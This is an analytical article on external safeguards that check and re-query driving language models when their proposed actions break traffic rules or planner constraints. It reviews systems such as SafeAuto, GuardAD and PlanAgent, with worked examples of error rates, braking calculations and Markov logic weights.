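# Checking and correcting the decisions of driving language models without retraining them

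## How a safeguard is wrapped around a driving language model

A driving language model is a language model whose output determines how a vehicle moves. It usually takes camera images as well as text. Since about 2023, researchers have connected such models to driving simulators and recorded road scenes, hoping that knowledge from general text would help in situations that are rare in driving datasets. However, the models sometimes output actions that break a traffic rule or lead to a collision, even when they can reproduce the rule correctly.

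A safeguard is a second program that sits between the model and the vehicle, offering an alternative to further training that leaves the model unchanged. It checks each proposed action against a set of rules. If the action breaks a rule, the safeguard can add a sentence identifying that rule to the model's input and run the model again. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. Its value depends on how often the second answer is safer than the first, and on what happens when it isn't.

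### What the model receives and returns

In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write a driving model as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of camera images, sometimes laser-scanner points, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the vehicle's state, such as speed and steering angle. F is the vision-language model that combines these inputs, and H converts the result into an action a. The action may be a phrase ("turn left"), a list of waypoints that the car should reach at fixed future times, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. Some models output the action themselves, while others pass a phrase or a coarse plan to a conventional planner, which works out the path.

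How much work the safeguard must do depends on the form of the model's action. It can check the rule "Do not accelerate at a red light" directly against the answer "accelerate". If the model outputs waypoints, the safeguard must first calculate from their spacing whether the car speeds up, and if it outputs throttle values, the safeguard must predict the car's motion.

One model can give several forms of output in turn. In *SafeAuto*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask their model three kinds of question. The first is about the action of the ego car (the car that the model drives), and the model might answer that the car is slowing to a stop. The second is about the reason for the action, and the third is about the control signals, which the model gives as a pair of numbers for speed and course. The numbers typically come last, so that they are conditioned on the action already given.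 Correcting the stated action therefore affects how the car drives only through that conditioning.

### Why a model breaks a rule it can state

*DriveQA* (2025), a benchmark modelled on the written driving test, tests rule knowledge on its own with questions on traffic law and right of way. A model can tell from such a question which rule is at stake, but a road scene gives no such cue and often involves several rules at once. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for these combinations, is based on the observation that models may identify single rules correctly and still fail when rules coexist or conflict. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) add two more causes of failure: language models have a limited grasp of vehicle dynamics, and they hallucinate, which includes missing or inventing facts about the scene. Writing the rules into the prompt doesn't remove these causes, and Zhang and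 colleagues check the action afterwards because of hallucination.

A less obvious cause is that the model's action may hardly depend on what it can state. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) points out that a vision-language model can report the traffic light correctly, but a planner is judged by the path it drives. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence by training driving models with parts of the data removed. Planning scores changed little when they removed the written reasoning, but fell sharply when they removed the car's own state and the navigation goal. A model trained on those text inputs alone, without images or reasoning, planned at least as well as the full version. Such a model cannot respond to a red light that appears only in the image, whatever it has learned about red lights.

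Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found a similar gap inside Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short reason and then generates a trajectory. They placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in simulation, and 58.1% of the sampled trajectories entered the space the obstacle occupied, even though a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's internal visual representation whether an obstacle was there. Turning a stopped vehicle broadside at 8 m raised the share of written reasons that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 m. The plan mostly followed the car's recent speed.

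Models differ in how often their trajectories match their text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took scenes in which a model's text committed it to the left or the right and checked which side its trajectory reached. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes. AutoVLA, which generates its reasoning and action in one sequence, matched in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset. The test uses only the trajectory's end point, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right presumably counts as a contradiction. The result may therefore somewhat understate Alpamayo-1.5's consistency, but the gap between the two models is still large.

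This matters for correction by text because a corrective sentence also has to change how the vehicle moves. The evidence is indirect, since these experiments changed the model's own reasoning, its images or its training data, and a new instruction in the input may have more influence than any of them. Still, the model may agree with a correction in its answer without changing its trajectory.

### A red light, step by step

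Suppose a car approaches a junction where the light is solid red. The model receives the images and the question, and its most probable answer, called the proposed action, is that the car accelerates through the junction.

The next step, grounding, turns the scene and the answer into predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. For the scene, SafeAuto uses an object detector, a version of YOLOv8 that Zhang and colleagues tuned on traffic lights and signs. The detector returns "SolidRedLight: true". A second language model, GPT-4o, maps the free-text answer onto a fixed list of actions and returns "Accelerate: true".

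The checker then compares the predicates with its rules. SafeAuto gives each rule a weight in a Markov logic network, a set of weighted rules that together assign a probability to every combination of facts. For one of its two datasets, the rule with the largest weight is that a solid red light implies no accelerating, no passing on the left and no yielding. The proposed action breaks this rule. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a later system by a different group, represents this step with an indicator δ, which equals 1 if the proposed action violates at least one active constraint and 0 otherwise. If δ = 0, the action goes straight to the vehicle.

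Here δ = 1, so the safeguard composes a corrective prompt that states the problem and the permitted actions. The GuardAD paper gives this example: "Red light detected. Only actions that stop or decelerate are allowed." GuardAD appends the prompt to the current text input, leaves the images and earlier frames unchanged, and re-queries the same model with the same decoding settings. If the model now answers that the car slows to a stop, that answer replaces the first one, the control values follow from it, and the car brakes.

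Each step can fail. If glare hides the traffic light from the detector, no rule becomes active and the car accelerates. If the model's sentence is vague ("the car proceeds"), GPT-4o may map it onto keeping speed, which the red-light rule as quoted doesn't forbid, so another rule would have to catch it. When asked again, the model may repeat its first answer. In GuardAD's equations, the second answer becomes the revised action without a further test. But in an early design by Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), described in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, the car kept its lane and braked if the regenerated choice also failed.

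### Four responses to a failed check

Besides asking the model again, a safeguard that finds a violation can remove the forbidden actions and take the model's highest-ranked remaining one (masking), replace the model's action with one the safeguard computes itself (override), or carry out a fixed cautious manoeuvre (a fallback action).

| Response | What the model must supply | What the safeguard must supply |
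|---|---|---|
| Re-query | A text input that influences the action, and time for a second run | A sentence on the broken rule or the allowed actions |
| Masking | Scores or a ranking over several candidate actions | A test that it can apply to every candidate |
| Override | Nothing beyond the proposed action | A method for computing a safe action of its own |
| Fallback action | Nothing beyond the proposed action | One fixed manoeuvre and a controller that can perform it |

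Masking suits a model that chooses from a short list of actions and exposes a score for each. If the scores are unavailable, a prompt can ask the model to rank the actions instead. In SanDRA, a system by Lin and colleagues, the language model ranks pairs of actions, one for speed and one for lane. The system checks the pairs in order and executes the first that passes verification, or a fail-safe trajectory if none does. A model that generates trajectories has no such list, so the safeguard would have to sample several trajectories and test each, and masking would leave no option if all of them were unsafe.

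For correction by text, the most important comparison is between re-querying the model and overriding its action. SafeAuto's logic network already computes the most probable action given the rules and the scene. A safeguard could simply execute that action, but SafeAuto uses it to rewrite the question and asks the model again. The rules cover only part of what matters on the road, and the model's second answer can still take account of the route or of an unusual scene that no predicate describes. The control values and the explanation also come from the same source as the action, so they are more likely to agree with it. However, the model can err again, whereas an override would satisfy the written rules by construction. Re-querying is better only if the benefit of the model's extra knowledge outweighs the harm from its extra errors.

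A fallback action such as braking is the simplest response to an alarm, but braking isn't always safe. The braking rule in the design by Wang and colleagues keeps a distance from the car ahead but doesn't account for the car behind. A safeguard that brakes at every alarm also stops the car for false alarms.

### What "model-agnostic" means

A safeguard is model-agnostic if it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It works without access to the model's weights or internal signals, and without training the model further.

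This is stricter than "training-free". Cercola and colleagues repaired much of the braking failure in Alpamayo-1.5 without changing its weights. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the share of trajectories that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. But their method adds a correction at each step of the process that generates the trajectory, so it needs access to the inside of that process and works only for models that use the same type of process.

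The label "plug-and-play" can also apply to only part of a system. Zhang and colleagues use it for SafeAuto, whose rule check does operate on outputs, but the complete system also fine-tunes the model with a new loss function and with retrieved driving examples. The GuardAD paper, by contrast, criticizes SafeAuto as tightly coupled to one model and one interface. But it also reports running SafeAuto as a baseline on three different models, so the coupling can't be very tight, at least for the rule check.

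GuardAD connected to three driving language models without retraining, but it helped some much more than others. On a benchmark of accident scenes, with GPT-4o judging which answers would end in an accident, the accident rate fell from 89.33% to 32.50% for Dolphins, from 64.13% to 35.61% for DriveLM, and from 53.92% to 43.05% for EM-VLM4AD. These are relative reductions of 64%, 44% and 20%. Even if a safeguard can connect to any model, its effect has to be measured again for each one, because how well a re-query works depends on the model's ability to read a correction and act on it.

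Some interfaces make it harder to correct a model's driving through its reasoning text. Manalu and colleagues note that one published model, OmniDrive, predicts its trajectory with a component that isn't conditioned on that text. A safeguard could get such a model to write text that follows a correction without changing the planned path.

### Counting the unsafe actions that remain

Five proportions are enough to describe a safeguard that asks once and executes the second answer:

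- u, the share of proposed actions that are unsafe;
- d, the share of those unsafe proposals that the checker flags;
- c, the share of flagged unsafe proposals whose second answer is safe;
- f, the share of safe proposals that the checker flags wrongly;
- h, the share of those wrongly flagged proposals that the re-query turns into unsafe ones.

An unsafe proposal stays unsafe unless the checker flags it and the model then corrects it, which happens with probability dc. A safe proposal becomes unsafe only if the checker flags it and the second answer is worse, which happens with probability fh. The residual unsafe rate, the share of final actions that are still unsafe, is therefore

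u(1 − dc) + (1 − u)fh.

To illustrate with made-up rates, suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and 200 of its proposals are unsafe (u = 0.2). The checker flags 160 of these (d = 0.8) and misses 40. The model corrects 112 of the 160 (c = 0.7) and fails on 48, which leaves 40 + 48 = 88 unsafe actions. The checker also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 safe proposals (f = 0.1), and the re-query makes 4 of them unsafe (h = 0.05). The total is 92 unsafe actions, or 9.2%, down from 20% without the safeguard.

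Even a perfect second answer, override or fallback would not correct the 40 missed cases, because the safeguard acts only when it flags a decision. Better wording of the corrective prompt can therefore help only with the 48 flagged cases.

The detection rate d and the correction rate c are multiplied together in the first term, so they can't be estimated separately from an experiment that reports only the unsafe rate before and after. If false alarms do no harm, a fall from 20% to 8.8% fits both d = 0.8 with c = 0.7 and d = 0.56 with c = 1. In the second case, every correction works, and the remaining unsafe decisions are all ones the detector missed. To measure how often corrections work, a study has to count the flagged cases separately.

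The second term, which looks negligible in the example, matters more as the model gets better. If u is 0.01 and the other four values stay the same, 1,000 of 100,000 decisions are unsafe at first, and 440 of those remain unsafe. But the checker also flags 9,900 safe decisions, and the re-query makes 495 of them unsafe. That leaves 935 unsafe decisions, hardly better than the 1,000 without a safeguard. If u were below about 0.9%, the same safeguard would make driving less safe. In benchmarks of accident scenes, u is much higher. When more than half of the unguarded answers lead to an accident, as in the GuardAD test, there are few safe proposals to spoil, so the benchmark provides little information about f and h.

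All of this measures whether decisions are safe, not whether they obey the rules. A hard stop, for example, can satisfy the red-light rule and still cause a rear-end collision.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers estimate these rates in two settings. In an open-loop test, they score the model's answers on recorded scenes, and the answers have no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, each answer moves the car, usually in a simulator such as CARLA, so the next frame depends on what the model answered.

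Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists what they can't measure: accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, and recovery. For example, if a model brakes slightly late in a closed-loop simulator, the error builds up until the car is over the stop line. This doesn't happen in a recording, because each new frame starts from the position and reduced speed that a human driver had already reached. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), notes that open-loop scores also tend to penalise valid alternatives to what the human did. Closed-loop scores are imperfect too, because they depend on the details of the controller and the simulator.

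How far open-loop and closed-loop results disagree depends on the open-loop score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for planners tested both ways. The traditional open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's path, had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score across seven planners. (Perfect agreement would be −1, because a smaller distance is better.) A newer open-loop score that counts collisions, lane departures and progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Even so, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight, ranked third in the open-loop test but fifth in closed-loop driving.

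Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which slows the car and so lowers its closed-loop score. If they are right, other safeguards could have the same problem, since most add caution. But their data support this explanation only weakly. Two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive in the open-loop test still drove better in the closed-loop test, and Wang and colleagues report that the scoring protocol used for this comparison excludes speed penalties from the driving score.

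*DriveE2E* (2025) argues that open-loop results keep some value when the scenes are difficult and varied, and in its own tests the planner with the largest open-loop error also drove worst. In principle, a model can do better in closed-loop tests, because it can correct a bad plan from one frame in the next. Cercola and colleagues tested whether this happens with the braking failure. In 24 simulated scenes where only braking could avoid a stopped car, Alpamayo-1.5 replanned repeatedly and slowed by about 2 m/s, but still hit the car in 13.

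Tests on recorded scenes miss two further problems with a safeguard that queries the model again. First, a real car keeps moving while the model runs a second time, whereas a recording, or a simulator that pauses for each answer, does not advance. Second, a correction changes the situation the model must handle next. If the car brakes for a false alarm, the model has to drive on from a stop in traffic that the recording never shows. Values of u, d, c, f and h from recorded scenes describe the situations that human drivers got into, but a corrected car gets into different ones.

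## Early designs that returned a planner's verdict to the model

The idea of asking a driving language model again after a failed check predates SafeAuto and GuardAD. In a design that Wang and colleagues published in December 2023, the car's path planner did the checking, rather than a list of traffic rules. GPT-4 chose a lane, and the planner looked for a collision-free path in it. If the planner found none, GPT-4 received that result as text and chose again.

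### A lane from GPT-4, a path from an optimiser

Wang and colleagues used HighwayEnv, a simple highway simulator, with a three-lane, one-way road. A template turned the scene into sentences that gave each nearby car's position, whether it was faster or slower than the ego car, how long until the two would collide, and what it would probably do next. GPT-4 received these sentences and no images. It returned a lane and a reason, and the choice held for five control steps.

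Model predictive control (MPC) produced the path. An MPC planner computes the best sequence of steering and acceleration values for the next few steps, applies the first, then repeats the calculation from the car's new position. *GAPL* (2026), a later paper on trajectory planning, gives a reason for dividing the work this way. Language models aren't designed to produce precise numbers, and an imprecise position or speed can make a trajectory unsafe even when the decision behind it is right.

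At time t, the planner takes GPT-4's lane ℓ and looks for controls w (acceleration and steering) over the next k steps that minimise

−xₜ₊ₖ + Σ ‖wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ‖

where x is the car's position along the road. The first term rewards progress and the second penalises abrupt changes in the controls. The solution also has to meet four conditions at every step i:

- sᵢ₊₁ = M(sᵢ, wᵢ): the car's state s (position and speed) changes as the vehicle model M predicts;
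- y_min ≤ yᵢ ≤ y_max: the car's sideways position y stays within the road;
- lane(yᵢ) = ℓ: the car drives in the chosen lane;
- |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≥ L and |xᵢ − qᵢ| ≥ L for every other car in lane ℓ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two ends of the interval in which the prediction places that car, and L is a minimum distance.

Without GPT-4's choice, the planner would also have to pick the lane. This would make the problem a mixed-integer nonlinear one, which combines whole-number choices with continuous ones and is harder to solve.

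### What a feasible problem proves

The problem is feasible if at least one sequence of controls meets all the conditions. Feasibility is a convenient check because a planner that finds such a sequence also has a path for the car to drive, whereas a separate checker could approve a lane in which the planner then finds no way through. GPT-4's answer is also easy to ground, since it is one of three lanes.

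If the problem is feasible, GPT-4 is told that "the verifier is happy" with its lane. If not, it is told that the lane may lead to a collision and that it should choose again. As Wang and colleagues describe it, this corrective prompt identifies the failed lane but not the car in the way. They mention other possible checkers, such as reachability analysis, which computes the states a vehicle could reach.

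A feasible path is safe only if the car moves as the vehicle model predicts and every other car stays inside its predicted interval. The design assumes both, but either assumption can fail, for example on an icy road or when another driver brakes without warning. The planner can then still find a feasible path for an unsafe proposal, so the checker misses the proposal and GPT-4 is not asked again. The planning problem also sets no condition on where the car ends up after k steps, so a path that is feasible now may lead to a position from which no safe path continues.

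Read literally, the third condition in the equations rules out every lane change, because the car starts in the old lane. The program presumably applies it only to later steps. Even then, the distance condition covers only cars in the chosen lane, so while the ego car is still changing lanes, the equations don't keep it away from a car ahead in the old lane.

The opposite error, in which GPT-4 is told that a safe lane is dangerous, is also possible. Wang and colleagues report that the version without a fixed lane was often infeasible. In the equations, fixing the lane only adds a condition, so any path that solves the fixed-lane problem also solves the free one. This suggests that the solver sometimes failed to find a path that existed, or that the program differs from the equations. If the solver can also miss existing paths when the lane is fixed, GPT-4 will sometimes receive a false warning.

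### Braking when no lane works

If GPT-4's new choice is infeasible too, the failsafe brakes the car in its lane with an acceleration of

−(v_e² − v_l²) / (2(g − ε))

where v_e is the ego car's speed, v_l the speed of the car ahead, g the gap between them and ε a safety margin. To be cautious, the failsafe measures the gap to the nearest position that the prediction allows for the car ahead.

If the ego car drives at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a car at 20 m/s, with a margin of 5 m, the result is −(900 − 400) / (2 × 35), or about −7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. If the car ahead held its speed, braking at 1.4 m/s² would be enough. The larger value is needed in a worse case, where both cars brake equally hard until they stop. At 7.1 m/s², the ego car needs 63 m to stop and the car ahead needs 28 m, a difference equal to the 35 m available.

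Wang and colleagues justify ignoring the car behind by noting that their car is set to drive faster than other traffic. That argument fails once their car brakes. In the example, it slows to 20 m/s within 1.4 s, so a car following at 25 m/s starts to catch up. Tests in HighwayEnv are unlikely to reveal this problem, because the other cars there use the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that slows a car for whatever is ahead of it.

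### Five episodes without a collision

Wang and colleagues' car had no collisions in five episodes of 300 control steps each. For comparison, they ran DriveLikeAHuman, an open-source system that also lets a language model drive in HighwayEnv. It collided in four of five trials, mostly within the first 50 steps, and in the fifth there was an error calling the language model.

The car in the 2023 test kept its clean record without driving slowly, averaging 34.3 m/s against 31.9 m/s for DriveLikeAHuman and a maximum of 40 m/s. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested two smaller language models as drivers in the same simulator, HighwayEnv, and found success rates of 72% to 94%, but the models often achieved them by slowing down or staying idle.

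The reported latency was 1.7 s, compared with 55.5 s for DriveLikeAHuman. But the new design called GPT-4 only at every fifth control step, while DriveLikeAHuman called its language model at every step. If 1.7 s is an average over all steps, a step that included a call could have taken up to 8.5 s. Wang and colleagues concede that neither latency is realistic for an actual car.

None of this shows that returning the failure to GPT-4 made the car safer. DriveLikeAHuman steers with a PID controller, which corrects the current deviation from a target without planning ahead, and its safety rule ignores how a vehicle moves. A car with an MPC planner would probably have done better even without feedback to GPT-4. The tested system also included the failsafe, which may have prevented collisions that GPT-4's second answer didn't. The paper doesn't report how many lanes were rejected or how many second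 choices passed, so neither the detection rate d nor the correction rate c can be estimated.

The sample is also tiny, at five episodes with no collisions. If the true chance of a collision were 45% per episode, this result would still occur about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on that chance is about 45%.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. The language model changes lanes in stages. It first stays in its lane, then moves halfway across to see how the car behind reacts, and then finishes the change. A reflection module checks whether the stages follow a valid order and whether a collision is too near, and returns any violation to the model as text. With all components on, every lane change succeeded without a collision. Without the reflection module, 92.3% succeeded, still with no collisions. Without the failsafe, 23.1% of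 episodes ended in a collision.

Wang and colleagues report 17 episodes, but the percentages for the two reduced versions fit 13. If 13 is correct, the car completed one fewer lane change without the feedback and had three collisions without the failsafe. The difference between three collisions and none in 13 episodes could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the language model still received the planner's own verdict when the reflection module was off. Still, the paper's best evidence suggests that the braking prevented the collisions and that the feedback helped the car complete its manoeuvre.

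### PlanAgent: asking again after a bad score

Half a year later, *PlanAgent* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The system gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, an overhead map of the scene and a short description of nearby traffic. GPT-4V then writes a line of code that runs the intelligent driver model with five settings: the lane to follow, the car to follow, a speed limit, and limits on acceleration and braking.

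Before the code controls the car, PlanAgent's reflection step simulates it briefly, assuming that other road users keep their speed, and scores the result on measures such as collision risk and comfort. If the score is at least 0.75, the code runs. Otherwise GPT-4V reasons through the scene again and writes new code. PlanAgent has no fallback action. After three attempts it runs the last version, even if that version also failed the check and an earlier one scored higher.

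Zheng and colleagues tested the system in closed loop, with and without the reflection step, on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded city driving. The scores below, out of 100, are for a set of unusually difficult scenes. PDM-Closed, a planner without a language model, is included for comparison.

| Planner | Other traffic replays the recording | Other traffic reacts to the car |
|---|---|---|
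| PDM-Closed | 65.07 | 75.18 |
| PlanAgent without reflection | 69.84 | 74.08 |
| PlanAgent with reflection | 72.51 | 76.82 |

Removing the reflection step lowered the score by about 2.7 points in both settings, more than removing either of two reasoning steps did. In reacting traffic, PlanAgent beat PDM-Closed only with the reflection step. PDM-Closed simulates several settings of the intelligent driver model and selects among them, so it gets much of the benefit of simulating first without a language model.

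The nuPlan score combines collisions and speeding with comfort, progress and similarity to a human driver, so a gain of 2.7 points doesn't show how many collisions were avoided. PlanAgent's check is probably still informative. It derives from the simulation inside PDM-Closed, and *LLM-Assist* (2024) found that this simulation predicted fairly reliably which scenes PDM-Closed would score badly in. However, that result concerns PDM-Closed's own plans, and PlanAgent simulates a shorter period.

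It is less clear that GPT-4V corrects anything. According to the paper, the model is told to start over but not what went wrong. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some new attempts would pass by luck. If each attempt failed the check 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three would fail in only 2.7% of cases, even if the notice had no effect. In practice, failures probably cluster in hard scenes, so retrying would help less than this. A fair control would draw the same number of attempts without telling the model that the previous one had failed. Zheng and colleagues report no such control, so their result supports checking and retrying but doesn't show that the notice helps the model correct its decisions.

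The retries are also slow. One GPT-4V call took about 5.6 s on average, so three attempts would take about 17 s, but the system needed a new plan for every 2 s of driving. *ASSCG* (2026), which examines when a planner should call a slow language model, similarly criticizes other designs that rely on frequent calls.

### Designs since 2025

*LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) combines a vision-language model with the team's earlier program for assembling MPC planners. It criticises the 2023 design for returning only a verdict to the model. If the model chooses a lane change and there is no gap, the planner rejects it. The traffic has not changed, so the model may choose the same lane again, leaving the car stuck behind a slow vehicle.

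Their planner first tries to make the request feasible. It keeps all the safety conditions of the current task and adds a penalty for violating those of the new one. This penalty steers the car towards a state where the lane change can begin, for example by adjusting its speed to match a gap. If this doesn't work within 50 control steps, the planner goes back to the previous task and reports the rejection to the model.

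In HighwayEnv, with GPT-4o as the model and a prompt about passengers in a hurry, this system completed all 30 episodes without a collision. A version that passed GPT-4o's decisions to a PID controller completed 4 of 30. In the full system, GPT-4o decided on 133 lane changes, of which the planner assisted 7 and rejected 2. Without the assistance, the planner rejected 17, and the car covered less distance on average.

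So the model received a rejection only twice in 30 episodes. Both times, the car's safety didn't depend on the model's next answer, because the planner had already returned to the previous task. When Atsuta and colleagues removed the safety instruction from the prompt, the planner had to assist 52 of 158 lane changes, but there were still no collisions. The planner could therefore make up for much worse proposals without the model improving them. Like the earlier tests, these were limited because the simulation paused whenever GPT-4o was answering.

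In *Reason–Imagine–Act*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) return the verdict one decision later. The language model picks a manoeuvre such as slowing down, and a learned model of traffic simulates one second of gentler and harder versions of it. The system executes the version with the best safety score and reports the outcome in the language model's next prompt. This avoids a second call to the language model, but the feedback comes too late to change that decision.

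Across 1,000 episodes in the CARLA simulator, adding the whole check raised the average share of the route completed from 61% to 80%. The collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.20%, but that is a drop from four collisions to two, too few to show an effect on safety. Stop-sign violations rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per route, perhaps partly because the car drove further. Sun and colleagues removed the simulation, selection and feedback together, so we can't tell from their test what the feedback contributed either.

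Some designs no longer rely on the model for safety. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), the language model occasionally adjusts the settings of an MPC planner, which alone enforces the safety conditions. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the model chooses the behaviour and MPC plans the trajectory. The control loop in these designs doesn't have to wait for the model, so a slow answer delays a change of plan but not braking.

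Other researchers have trained models to revise their own plans. *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that one to three rounds of revision resolved most safety violations. In *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026), reinforcement learning with a basic driving reward gave a planning score of 88.9. Adding a reward for reflecting when needed raised it to 90.5, and the model reflected in 22.9% of cases. Both methods change the model's weights, so they aren't model-agnostic.

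## SafeAuto: traffic rules as weighted logic

A planner that checks only for collisions will accept a path through a red light if the junction is empty. SafeAuto, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, checks the model's action against traffic rules instead. If the action that best fits its weighted rules conflicts with the model's answer, SafeAuto prompts the model again.

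The driving model is Video-LLaVA, which takes images and video and builds on the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on two datasets of recorded driving. BDD-X consists of short videos, each with a written description of what the car does and why. DriveLM consists of single moments captured by six cameras, with multiple-choice questions about speed and steering and a task of predicting the car's path over the next three seconds. The test sets contain 2,123 conversations for BDD-X and 685 for DriveLM, and all the results are open-loop. On BDD-X, the reference answer describes what a human driver did, so a wrong answer may be a misdescription of the car's motion rather than a dangerous decision.

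### From the driver's handbook to formulas

GPT-4o extracted the rules from the California Driver Handbook in two steps. It first rewrote each passage as sentences that state a condition, an action the driver should or should not take, and any exceptions. It dropped advice that involves no driving action, such as checking the mirrors. It then translated the sentences into logic, using a fixed list of actions. It had to keep obligations and prohibitions and ignore anything a driver "may" do.

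The rule for stop signs, in the simple form that Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, is

StopSign(x) ⇒ Stop(x) ∨ Decelerate(x)

where x is the current scene, ⇒ means "implies" and ∨ means "or".

The instructions to GPT-4o included a sample rule about double yellow lines, with exceptions for construction detours and marked entrances to carpool lanes, but none of the final formulas has an exception. Their conditions cover only traffic lights, signs, lane markings, the car's recent motion and the model's own answer. No formula requires the car to give way to a pedestrian or to keep its distance from the car ahead.

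Only ten of the 35 formulas for BDD-X have a light or a sign as their condition, although Zhang and colleagues describe the set as based on traffic rules. The other 25 favour what the car has been doing or what the model has answered.

| Type of formula | Example from BDD-X | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rule | No-left-turn sign ⇒ don't turn left | 10 | 15 |
| Recent motion | Car was decelerating ⇒ decelerate or stop | 9 | 7 |
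| Model's answer | Model says "stop" ⇒ stop | 16 | 7 |

### From a scene and an answer to facts

For grounding, Zhang and colleagues tuned the YOLOv8 detector on about 23 minutes of video from San Diego. The video has nearly 114,000 labelled traffic lights but fewer than 8,000 labelled signs. On BDD-X, the detector receives only the last of the eight frames given to the model, so a light hidden in that frame is missing from the facts. On DriveLM, the detector receives the three forward-facing images, and the lane markings come from the dataset's map.

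The facts are either true or false, with no degree of confidence, and they don't record which lane a light controls. As SafeAuto is described, a red light for the neighbouring lane could make "SolidRedLight" true.

GPT-4o supplies the facts about recent motion. On BDD-X, it takes the last seven values of speed, curvature, acceleration and course, and chooses one word for the speed and one for the direction, such as "decelerate" and "straight". It also maps the driving model's answer to one or more of the 16 listed actions. For example, "The car is slowing down and then comes to a stop" becomes Decelerate and Stop. DriveLM's answers come from a fixed list, so a lookup table is enough to map them to actions.

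Zhang and colleagues report no error rates for the detector or for these conversions on BDD-X and DriveLM. They say that better predicate extraction could improve the check.

### How the network weighs the rules

The formulas form a Markov logic network, a type of model that Richardson and Domingos described in 2006. A "world" in such a network is one complete assignment of true or false to every predicate. The probability of a world X is

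P(X) = (1/Z) exp(Σ w_f n_f(X))

where the sum runs over all formulas f, w_f is the weight of formula f, n_f(X) is the number of ways of filling in f that make it true in X, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every SafeAuto formula refers to a single scene, so n_f(X) is either 1 or 0. The probability therefore depends on the total weight of the formulas that are true.

Breaking a formula with weight w divides a world's relative probability by e^w, so only an infinite weight would make that probability zero and the formula an absolute rule. A formula counts as true when its condition is false. When there is no stop sign, the stop-sign rule therefore adds the same weight to every world and doesn't affect the comparison.

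At the time of the check, the scene, the recent motion and the model's answer are known. SafeAuto calls these observed facts O and the possible actions U, and looks for

U* = argmax P(U | O),

the most probable combination of actions given the facts. The search is quick because Zhang and colleagues list the combinations in advance. There are several dozen for BDD-X and 12 for DriveLM, one for each pairing of four speeds with three directions.

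Suppose a car is slowing down as it approaches a red light, and the model answers "accelerate". This example has three possible actions and three relevant formulas, with weights chosen for illustration. A number in one of the last three columns means the formula is true for that action.

| Formula | Weight | Stop | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "accelerate" ⇒ accelerate | 2 | – | – | 2 |
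| Red light ⇒ don't accelerate | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Car was decelerating ⇒ slow down or stop | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| e to the power of the total | | 54.6 | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| Probability | | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Stopping is the most probable action, which contradicts the model's answer, so SafeAuto queries the model again. Raising the first weight from 2 to 5 brings the total for accelerating to 5 and its probability to 66.5%, with 24.5% for stopping and 9.0% for keeping speed. The network's most probable action now matches the model's answer, so SafeAuto doesn't query the model again, even though the detector has found the red light and the answer breaks the rule. In this example, the model's answer stands whenever its weight exceeds 4, the combined weight of the two formulas against it.

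The outcome also depends on what the car was doing before. If it was holding its speed, a different BDD-X formula applies and favours keeping speed or accelerating. With the original weights of 2, 3 and 1, the totals are 3 for stopping, 4 for keeping speed and 3 for accelerating. Keeping speed is the most probable action, at 57.6%, so SafeAuto would have the model keep its speed towards a red light.

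In the real system, Zhang and colleagues trained the weights to make the correct actions as probable as possible, using recorded driving and, for rare or dangerous situations, simulated combinations of facts. A formula's weight therefore reflects how well it predicts the correct action, not how much harm a violation would do. The model's answers get more weight the more often they are right.

The overview figure in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives weights of 10.02 for the red-light rule, 8.47 for no-left-turn signs and 8.03 for stop signs. The formulas that favour the model's answer have higher weights, at 10.51 for "keep" and 10.55 for "stop". According to the published text, the red-light rule has the highest weight on BDD-X, which fits the figure only if "highest" means highest among the traffic rules. The figure doesn't include the weight for "accelerate". If it's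 also about 10.5, and the car's recent motion doesn't favour either action, the network would rate accelerating at a red light about 1.6 times as likely as keeping speed.

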